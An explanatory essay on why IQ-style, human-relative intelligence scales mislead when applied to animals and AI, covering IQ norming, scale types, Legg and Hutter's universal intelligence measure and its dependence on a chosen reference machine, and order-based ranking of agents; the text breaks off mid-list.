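# Why human-relative scales of intelligence mislead when comparing humans with non-human minds

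## What a human-relative scale of intelligence is

A human-relative scale of intelligence is a scale of ability based on how people compare with one another. IQ is the best-known example, and others include school grades and the phrase "human level" when applied to a machine. Psychologists built the first intelligence tests in the early twentieth century to find schoolchildren who needed help, and schools, clinics and courts still rely on tests descended from them. People also apply these scales to minds they were not designed for, as when they say that a dog has the understanding of a two-year-old, that a chatbot has the IQ of a graduate student, or that an imagined machine is a thousand times smarter than Einstein. However, the scales are based on differences among people, and a dog or a chatbot need not differ from people in the way that people differ from each other.

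### How an IQ score is made

An intelligence test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. Even an item's difficulty is relative to people. As *Binet's Error* (2017) explains, test designers count how often people answer an item correctly, and an item that most people get right is easy. A person's raw score is the number of points they earn on a set of items. It means little until the tester compares it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people who took the same test. The norm group for the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), a widely used test for adults, had 2,020 members aged 16 to 90. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, report that the publisher tested them between February 2023 and January 2024 and matched them to the US census by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region.

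Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) shows how IQ is calculated, using a fictional woman of 70. She earns 16 raw points on Matrix Reasoning, where the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern. That puts her at the 75th percentile of her age group, and a table converts it to a scaled score of 12. Scaled scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 3. Her scaled scores on the seven core subtests are 14, 15, 11, 12, 10, 9 and 11, which add up to 82. A second table converts 82 to a full-scale IQ of 111, the 77th percentile. The publisher constructs these tables so that the average IQ at each age is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. In symbols, IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations a person scores above or below the average for their age. Hers is about 0.73.

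The same 16 points on Matrix Reasoning would have earned her a 9 instead of a 12 if the publisher had compared her with people aged 20 to 34. Her raw score of 40 on Vocabulary would have earned a 16 instead of a 15. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored the whole adult norm group on the tables for ages 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8 on those tables, but would have averaged 100 on the tables for their own age.

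Norms also go out of date. Americans' performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so a person who takes an old test is compared with a lower-scoring group and gets an inflated score. Under guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability, clinicians should therefore subtract 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. US law bars the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, so in capital cases this correction can determine whether a prisoner may be executed. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman found that the rise had slowed to about 1.2 points a decade by the time of the WAIS-5, which makes the size of the correction uncertain.

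Psychologists call this kind of score norm-referenced because it gives the test-taker's position within a reference group. A criterion-referenced score, such as a typing speed of sixty words a minute or a pass in a driving test, shows what the test-taker can do regardless of how others perform.

### IQ 200 and "twice as intelligent"

On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, an IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average of 100. Warne, in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, calculates that about one person in 76 billion would score that high on the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution to which publishers fit their scores. That is about nine times the number of people alive, so no norm group could locate such a person. Data are scarce even at far lower scores. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 180 Mean* reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group for the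 Wechsler children's test reached 150 on any composite score, and the curve beyond that range is extrapolated.

The famous IQs above 200 mostly come from an older formula, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as an average ten-year-old scored 200, which is remarkable but far less rare than one in 76 billion. Giving a machine an IQ of 200 in the modern sense means claiming that one person in 76 billion would have done as well on the same items. This is an odd claim because it describes the machine by comparing it to a person who probably does not exist, and it leaves open what the machine could do with other items.

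The phrase "twice as intelligent" has a different fault, and the standard terms for describing it come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. He classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale gives only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. His example was the hardness of minerals, which mineralogists rank from 1 to 10 by which stone scratches which. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and converting between them takes multiplying by one constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal steps and a true zero, and "twice" is meaningful only on a scale of this kind. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit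 are 68 and 50.

The same check works on IQ. If two people score 140 and 70, the first score is double the second. On the scaled-score system, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the same results become 18 and 4, and the first score is four and a half times the second. The people haven't changed, so neither ratio measures how much more intelligent one is than the other.

Researchers dispute whether IQ has equal steps. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, calls it an interval scale but warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136, and that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, hold that the scores are ordinal at best. They point out that anyone can verify with a ruler that the gap between 65 and 80 centimetres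 equals the gap between 100 and 115, but nobody can verify this for the same gaps in IQ, because a standard deviation measures how scattered a group is and is not a unit of ability. Stevens, who devised these scale types, put intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and he allowed psychologists to keep computing averages from them because the practice was often fruitful. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, think his scheme does more harm than good as a guide to data analysis. That dispute is largely about which calculations are legitimate, and settling it would not give IQ a true zero.

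A ratio scale of intelligence might still be possible. Haier thinks research on raising intelligence needs one, and he suggests reaction times in milliseconds as a candidate, a measure the psychologist Arthur Jensen had championed. Milliseconds have a true zero, but reaction times measure speed on simple tasks, and a pocket calculator would score very well on speed.

### Scores for test-takers who are not people

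Tests of AI systems usually report the percentage of items solved, which is a criterion-referenced score. The score becomes human-relative when someone compares it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample of people. These baselines vary widely in quality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites two of them in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 80%, and the leading model he cites scored about 60%. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, his baseline is one computer science doctoral student who was not fond of mathematics and scored 40%. A model that scores 50% on MATH has beaten that student, but this is weak evidence that it is above human level.

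Scores also depend on the interface, meaning how the task reaches the test-taker and how the answers come back. Pearson offers separate "nonverbal", "nonmotor" and "motor-reduced" scores beside the full-scale IQ, so that examiners can allow for trouble with speech or using a pencil. The gaps are small for the specimen woman, who scores 101 on the nonverbal index and 109 on the nonmotor one. An octopus or a language model may fail because of the interface before it can attempt the problem.

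### The short line and the long line

One well-known criticism of the everyday scale keeps the single line but extends it beyond the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used two diagrams in his lectures and described them in the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The first is a horizontal line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which covers the minds a person deals with in daily life. The second runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the village idiot and Einstein, who are close together, and continues far to the right of both. Yudkowsky places the two men close together because their brains have the same parts, a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. He thinks the distance from either of them to a chimpanzee is vastly greater.

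At a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the long line and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had grown up with science fiction about computers the size of planets, and he thought those belonged at the right-hand end. He admits in the same essay that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy, so we can't tell from this exchange which of them was right about the scale.

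Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky posted the essay, questioned the scale. One asked what the unit was. Everybody agreed on the order of the marks, he wrote, but Einstein might be 20% smarter than an ordinary person or ten times smarter, depending on a scale that nobody had specified. Another pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same anatomical argument the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. Anna Salamon distinguished two scales. The first plots how much design effort a mind requires, and on it the step from chimpanzee to human dwarfs any difference between humans, because evolution took so much longer to produce it. The second plots what a mind can accomplish, and on it the comparison is much less obvious. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales, but replied that a sufficiently biased measure, such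 as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can produce any gap one likes. He added that achievement also depends on luck, since an Einstein shut in an asylum would have published nothing.

Salamon's distinction seems to resolve most of the disagreement. Hofstadter's placing is reasonable if the line shows achievements in physics, and Yudkowsky's if it shows differences in brain design. The long line corrects the mistake of treating the span of human ability as the span of possible ability. But it still has only one dimension, so every mind on it, real or imagined, is to the left or right of every other. If a chimpanzee outdid people at some task, the line could not show it.

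### School grades for machines

Aschenbrenner builds the same kind of scale from school years. He compares GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler because it could produce a few plausible sentences and barely count to five. He compares GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler, able to manage some basic poetry and arithmetic, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler, able to write sophisticated code and beat most high schoolers on college entrance exams. He plots these stages against the growth of computing power and expects another jump of the same size by 2027. He calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and notes that GPT-4 is uneven, but he still uses the scale in his forecast. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the high-schooler comparison the first leap of faith in his argument.

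A school grade implies a set of abilities as well as a rank. Children pass through the grades in a fixed order, so anyone who hears "high schooler" assumes that the earlier stages are complete. The newsletter Notes from the Circus objects that the distance from preschool to high school may not be a quantity, only a series of changes that human children happen to go through in order. A program that writes good code but fails at something a six-year-old can do has not regressed, because it never went through those stages.

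Psychologists had a version of this argument a century ago. US Army tests from the First World War had put the average "mental age" of American adults at about fourteen, which alarmed newspaper readers. The journalist Walter Lippmann complained in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that numbers lead people to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule or a pair of scales. Some competent army surgeons had also scored low. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that the finding meant only that scores on these particular tests stop rising at about fourteen, while adults go on gaining knowledge and skill all their lives.

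Psychologists still quote a sentence from Boring's article, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring was proposing to start from a narrow definition and widen it as researchers found correlations between test scores and other measured abilities. He applied the same rule to animals. Learning a maze or opening a puzzle box does not count as a test of intelligence in his sense until somebody shows that it correlates with the other measures, which nobody had done by 1923.

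### What stands in the way, and what speaks for the scale

Putting other minds on a human-relative scale raises three difficulties. The first is mathematical, because a scale independent of humans would need a neutral way to choose and weight problems, and the formal definitions so far depend on a choice made before the measuring starts. The second is that people select the test material, usually because it separates one person from another or because they find it interesting. The third is that the judges are also human, and people understand poorly how their own minds work and which of their abilities are hard.

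The opposing view, that a rough single scale tracks something real, has considerable support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. Haier warns about the units but counts intelligence testing among psychology's great successes, because the scores predict many outcomes outside the testing room. The scores are also stable: Winter, Trudel and Kaufman report that when 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their full-scale scores correlated at 0.93. None of this requires a true zero or even equal steps. Alfred Binet, who made the first practical intelligence test, knew that it was not strictly a measure and, according to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), thought it as good as one for practical purposes. The readers who argued over Yudkowsky's line in 2008 did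 not much dispute its order of mouse, chimpanzee, human. A defender of the single scale can say that the mineralogists' hardness scale has no unit either, yet a jeweller can use it to predict which stone will scratch which.

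## The universal intelligence measure and its dependence on a chosen machine

The best-known attempt at a scale of intelligence that isn't based on humans is *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). *Universal Intelligence* rejects IQ-type scores for machines because an IQ is a position in a group. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group would keep changing as technology advanced. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent's score not to depend on how other agents scored. After surveying definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they settled on the definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

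### The formula, term by term

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. Each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds on average. With biased coins, a good agent would eventually detect the bias and change its guess.

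Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a rule that likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Neither rule depends on what the agent is made of, so π could describe a program or a person pressing buttons. Rewards replace spoken instructions, much as food does when a trainer teaches a dog.

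The next term, V, is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment. Which of two agents earns more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 each and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. A discount rate on later rewards would settle which agent is better, but somebody would have to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much early and late rewards count. V is therefore always between 0 and 1.

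Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

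The universal intelligence measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, or K, to measure simplicity. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero in a loop. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K because no program much shorter than the record is likely to reproduce it. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs all the programs. A universal computer can imitate any other computer if it first receives a suitable interpreter program.

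An environment with complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. The whole measure, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

### What the formula favours

Because the weights halve with every additional bit of program length, the simplest environments dominate the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion. An agent that fails in very simple environments cannot compensate by excelling in complicated ones. Legg and Hutter give the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which can only play chess. A program for the game of chess is fairly long, so chess adds little to the score. Deep Blue therefore ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which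 action paid off after which observation and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter think this order is correct, since they want to measure general ability.

Legg and Hutter are much less sure where a person would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and the environments in the formula send arbitrary symbols. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, and that finding out would require experiments.

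In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, questioned the measure's use of Occam's razor. He pointed out that the razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs in this measure are the questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He also saw that this is difficult to arrange, because if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which means the formula needs some other source of weights.

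Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, some run forever, and no general method can tell which are which. Finding a short program shows only that K is no larger than that program's length. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test, and they compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which nobody can fully check either. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) instead changes the definition, replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. A laboratory can compute that score, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights.

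AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before the measure existed, has the highest possible Υ. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because it also depends on K, which can't be computed.

Legg and Hutter state that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that every model of computation proposed so far has turned out to be equally powerful, which suggests that computation is not the product of any culture or species. They concede that changing the reference machine can change how two agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

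### Two agents on two machines

A toy case shows how the choice of reference machine can change the ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, E1 and E2, and two reference machines, M and N. On M, the shortest program for E1 has 1 bit and the shortest program for E2 has 3 bits. On N, the lengths are swapped. Agent A is good at E1, and agent B is good at E2.

| | Weight on M | Weight on N | Agent A | Agent B |
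|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in E1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward in E2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score on M | | | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Score on N | | | 0.2125 | 0.4375 |

A's score on M is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475, and the other three scores are calculated the same way. A is nearly twice as intelligent as B when measured with machine M and less than half as intelligent when measured with machine N, although the agents and their rewards are the same in both cases.

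In work on Kolmogorov complexity (K), the standard answer to worries about the reference machine is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first receives an interpreter, so changing machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length, which is the same for every object. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is in the billions of bits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all machines.

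The theorem also holds in the toy case, where K never changes by more than 2 bits, yet the ranking still reverses. Adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a factor, so a change of 2 bits can make a weight four times larger or smaller. A's score might fall by a factor of four while B's rose by a factor of four, so A would need more than 16 times B's score to be sure of keeping its lead. With interpreters of 100 bits, A would need more than 2^200 times B's score. The theorem's constant is small relative to K for very complex objects, but the measure gives most of its weight to very simple ones.

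The invariance theorem does limit the effect of odd initial weights when these weights are used to predict sequences. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data correct it, and the number of extra mistakes it makes has a fixed limit. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make some action look terrible, it may never try that action and so never get the evidence that would correct the weights.

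### Hibbard's one-bit environment

In the shorter version of his paper, presented at a 2009 conference, Hibbard proved that for any environment there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

One can modify an ordinary universal machine so that a single environment, such as chess against a fixed opponent, gets almost all the weight. The new machine runs the chess environment when its program is the single bit "1". If the program begins with eleven zeros, the machine drops them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. If the program begins with one to ten zeros followed by a 1, the machine never halts. The new machine is still universal, because it can run anything the ordinary machine can with eleven extra bits. But chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half, while all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth.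 Requiring more zeros makes their combined weight as small as one likes.

Every agent's score on this machine is half its expected reward at chess, plus at most a thousandth. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter rank below an agent based on a crude table of past rewards, would score near the top. In his longer paper, Hibbard uses the same method against AIXI, with an environment that stores a table of what AIXI would do in its first *n* steps. It gives AIXI no reward at any of those steps and gives some other agent full reward at all of them. On a machine that makes this environment simple, the other agent can outscore AIXI.

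### The dogmatic prior

Hutter later helped prove much stronger results. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start from the fact that a reference machine amounts to a set of weights on environments. Averaging all environments with those weights gives one blended environment, called a universal mixture, and an agent's intelligence is its expected reward in that mixture. AIXI is defined as the agent that does best in the mixture, so every reference machine has its own AIXI. Leike and Hutter also show that adding extra weight to a single environment still gives a universal mixture, as long as every other environment keeps some weight.

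They then choose a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do after any history. It can be any policy a computer could follow, and one of their examples is "do nothing". They design an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows this policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever after, which they call hell. Finally, they build a new mixture that gives this environment nearly all the weight, say 99%, and the ordinary mixture the remaining 1%.

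With the new weights, AIXI compares two options at each step. If it keeps to the policy, it expects what the policy would earn in the ordinary mixture. If it departs, it has a 99% chance of hell and a 1% chance of something better, so departing is worth at most 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01. Experience never changes these odds, because the two parts of the mixture produce identical observations until the agent departs. Leike and Hutter call this set of weights a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

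It follows that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine (Corollary 15). The proof uses the dogmatic prior for that policy. The AIXI defined by that machine has the maximum score, and it behaves like the policy for all the steps that noticeably affect the score, so the policy must score almost the same. Even a policy of doing nothing therefore gets nearly the maximum intelligence score on a suitable machine.

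Corollary 13 applies the trick to a bad policy. On any ordinary machine, some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because a program can store the worst possible agent's opening moves in a table and play them. A dogmatic prior for that policy produces an AIXI that plays the same moves. This AIXI is the most intelligent agent on its own machine but close to the least intelligent on the ordinary one.

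In Corollary 14, Leike and Hutter keep AIXI the same and choose a measure that gives it a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left". They define an environment where going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

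"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also describes a machine on which all agents that care only about a fixed number of steps get the same score. Each of the machine's programs begins with a string of bits that secretly flips some of the agent's actions, and all such strings have equal weight. As a result, the agent's two possible actions have the same consequences on average. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective" and also shows that every agent meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality.

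*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that learn among other agents, uses the same technique. In one lemma, it designs a universal machine whose mixture closely approximates a chosen environment.

### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose these machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A defender of the measure can reply that it only requires a sensible machine, just as measuring length only requires a sensible ruler. This reply would be strong if there were a principled way to tell natural machines from contrived ones.

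In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller, a mathematician then at the Technical University of Berlin, looked for a way to distinguish natural machines from unnatural ones. His example starts with a string of a million coin tosses, for which an ordinary machine has no short program. A contrived machine prints the string when the program is "0", and when the program starts with "1" it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Both machines are universal, but the contrived one needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

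Müller turned this idea into a random walk. Feeding a universal machine a random bit can make it behave like a different machine from then on, so a stream of random bits leads from machine to machine. If the walk settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. He proved that it does not settle, because there are chains of machines in which each one is almost certain to lead to the next, and the walk can follow such a chain and never return. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

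He also found a more general reason for the failure. If we relabel all the outputs of a collection of machines by a fixed rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, the machines imitate one another exactly as easily as before. Comparing how easily they do so therefore cannot show which labels are the natural ones. Müller concludes that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". His theorems prove this only for his own method, but the argument that it holds for every other method is persuasive, since any description of the world in bits involves a choice of labels.

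A more modest proposal is to limit the length of the interpreters. A candidate machine would qualify only if it and some standard machine could each imitate the other with a short program. This would exclude Müller's contrived machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, it only moves the choice to the standard machine. The limit would also have to be tight. By their calculation, a dogmatic machine like the one above needs only about seven bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter must contain a description of the policy, which is very short for a policy such as "do nothing". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from these results that any class of machines with good properties for prediction must exclude machines that assign arbitrary weights, though this requirement does not single out one machine.

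Giving all environments the same weight does not avoid the problem either. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. He proved that every agent then has the same intelligence, because the environments' past behaviour carries no information about their future behaviour. A useful measure therefore has to favour some environments over others. Hibbard recommended writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He wrote that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on "the intuition we develop from using our minds in the physical world". This is a sensible way to choose a machine, but the resulting scale is not independent of people.

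### A version that runs on real computers

Legg still expected a simple and fairly natural machine to work well, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and let each program act as an environment. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so no separate weighting is needed. They discarded programs that ran too long. A random bit at the start of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They called the resulting measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

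Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are increasingly refined versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in that order from lowest to highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which it delivered observations and rewards, made no qualitative difference.

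This is evidence that the measure can give sensible results, and Legg and Veness are somewhat reassured that BF was the first machine they tried. It was also the only one, and they acknowledge that it is a single data point. They expected a machine like the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to favour those built from logical rules. Computer scientists use both languages, and neither is contrived. Legg and Veness argue that a very powerful agent like AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test, but they agree that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents.

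The agents in the experiment were also closely related. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and HLQ(λ) is Q(λ) with an automatic learning rate. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, changing the reference machine cannot put it behind. The choice of machine matters when each agent does better in some environments, as with A and B in the toy case, or a person and a chess computer.

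### Language models as the reference machine

A recent variant bases the choice of machine on human culture. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures the difficulty of sequence puzzles with a large language model as the reference machine. The programs are hints in ordinary English, such as "chemical elements". A hint takes more bits the lower the probability the model assigns it, and the measure adds the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to continue the sequence. Counting the steps makes the complexity computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity (K). Hernández-Orallo argues that using a language model makes the measure meaningful for people and relevant to current AI, but he lists among its limitations that the puzzles are in English and dominated by Western culture.

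He repeated the measurements with three small language models as the reference machine, and two of the tested models swapped places, as A and B did. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 solves two thirds of the puzzles up to a difficulty of 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does so only up to 59 bits. With Phi-4, the figures are 59 bits for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite. Most of the twelve models he tested keep roughly the same places, and the swap may be due to chance, since only 51 puzzles were approved with Qwen3-14B and 38 with Phi-4.

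## Whether different minds can be ranked in one order at all

Legg and Hutter's measure gives each agent a number that depends on how someone weights the environments. Mineralogists' hardness scale ranks minerals without measuring how much harder one is than another. Perhaps we could likewise say which of two agents is more intelligent without saying by how much, and so avoid choosing weights.

### Dominance

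The most cautious rule for ranking two agents is dominance. Agent A dominates agent B over a set of environments if A earns at least as much reward as B in every one of them and more in at least one. No weighting of the environments can then put B ahead. If each agent earns more than the other in some environment, the rule leaves them unranked. An order that can leave pairs unranked is called a partial order.

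An agent is "Pareto optimal" if no other agent dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is (Theorem 18), so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

The proof constructs a counterexample to any claim that one agent dominates another. Suppose someone claims that agent R dominates agent P. The two must act differently at some point, or they would always get the same reward. Say they first differ after three rounds, when P presses left and R presses right. Then we can construct an environment that produces exactly those three rounds of observations and rewards, and afterward gives a reward of 1 in every round if the fourth action was "left" and 0 in every round otherwise. P gets more reward than R in this environment, so R does not dominate P.

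Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are computable even if P is not, because the program stores only a short history and one action. They also need only finitely many internal states, so excluding complicated environments would not help. Swapping left and right gives an environment where R earns more than P. Dominance over all computable environments therefore cannot rank any two agents whose differences affect their rewards, including AIXI and an agent that always presses the same button.

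Leaving out buddy environments means choosing which environments count, and dominance was supposed to make that choice unnecessary. Yet any sensible examiner would leave them out, because they seem unfair to an agent that cannot know in advance which button gives the reward.

### Environments as voters

Samuel Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, tried a less demanding rule. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats the environments as voters in an election. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there. The obvious way to count the votes is by simple majority, but that can go in a circle, as in this toy case with three agents and three environments:

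| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in E1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Reward in E2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B, C, A |
| Reward in E3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | C, A, B |

A beats B in E1 and E3, B beats C in E1 and E2, and C beats A in E2 and E3. By majority vote, A is more intelligent than B, B is more intelligent than C, and C is more intelligent than A. Alexander notes that many practical methods for comparing AI agents have this fault. Adding up the rewards avoids the circle but produces a three-way tie at 1.8. If we give any one environment slightly more weight than the others, the overall ranking becomes the ranking in that environment.

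A better way of counting votes would not solve the problem, according to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem covers rules that turn any combination of voters' rankings into a single consistent ranking of three or more candidates. Arrow's first requirement, unanimity, is that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the final ranking does too. His second, independence, is that the final order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on where they place a third. He proved that with a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which the final ranking always copies the preferences of one particular voter.

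A dictator in Alexander's election would be a single environment that settles every comparison between agents. Alexander shows why that would be a poor test of intelligence. For any agent, one could build a second agent that repeats the first one's recorded actions in that environment while ignoring everything it observes. Both would earn the same reward, so they would count as equally intelligent.

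Legg and Hutter's formula avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, but it has to assign weights to the environments. Alexander ignores the size of rewards, so winning by 10,000 counts for no more than winning by 0.00001. He argues that this loses little, because for every environment there is another that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times larger.

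### An order that nobody can write down

Arrow's theorem applies to a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. The economists Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, a voting rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator, and Alexander applied their result to agents. For each pair of agents, his election has three candidates: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal.

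To decide the winner he uses an ultrafilter, which is a list of the groups of environments that count as a majority. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the four rules that such a list must follow:

- An empty group is not a majority.
- A majority that gains members is still a majority.
- If a group is not a majority, the environments outside it are.
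- The environments that two majorities have in common are also a majority.

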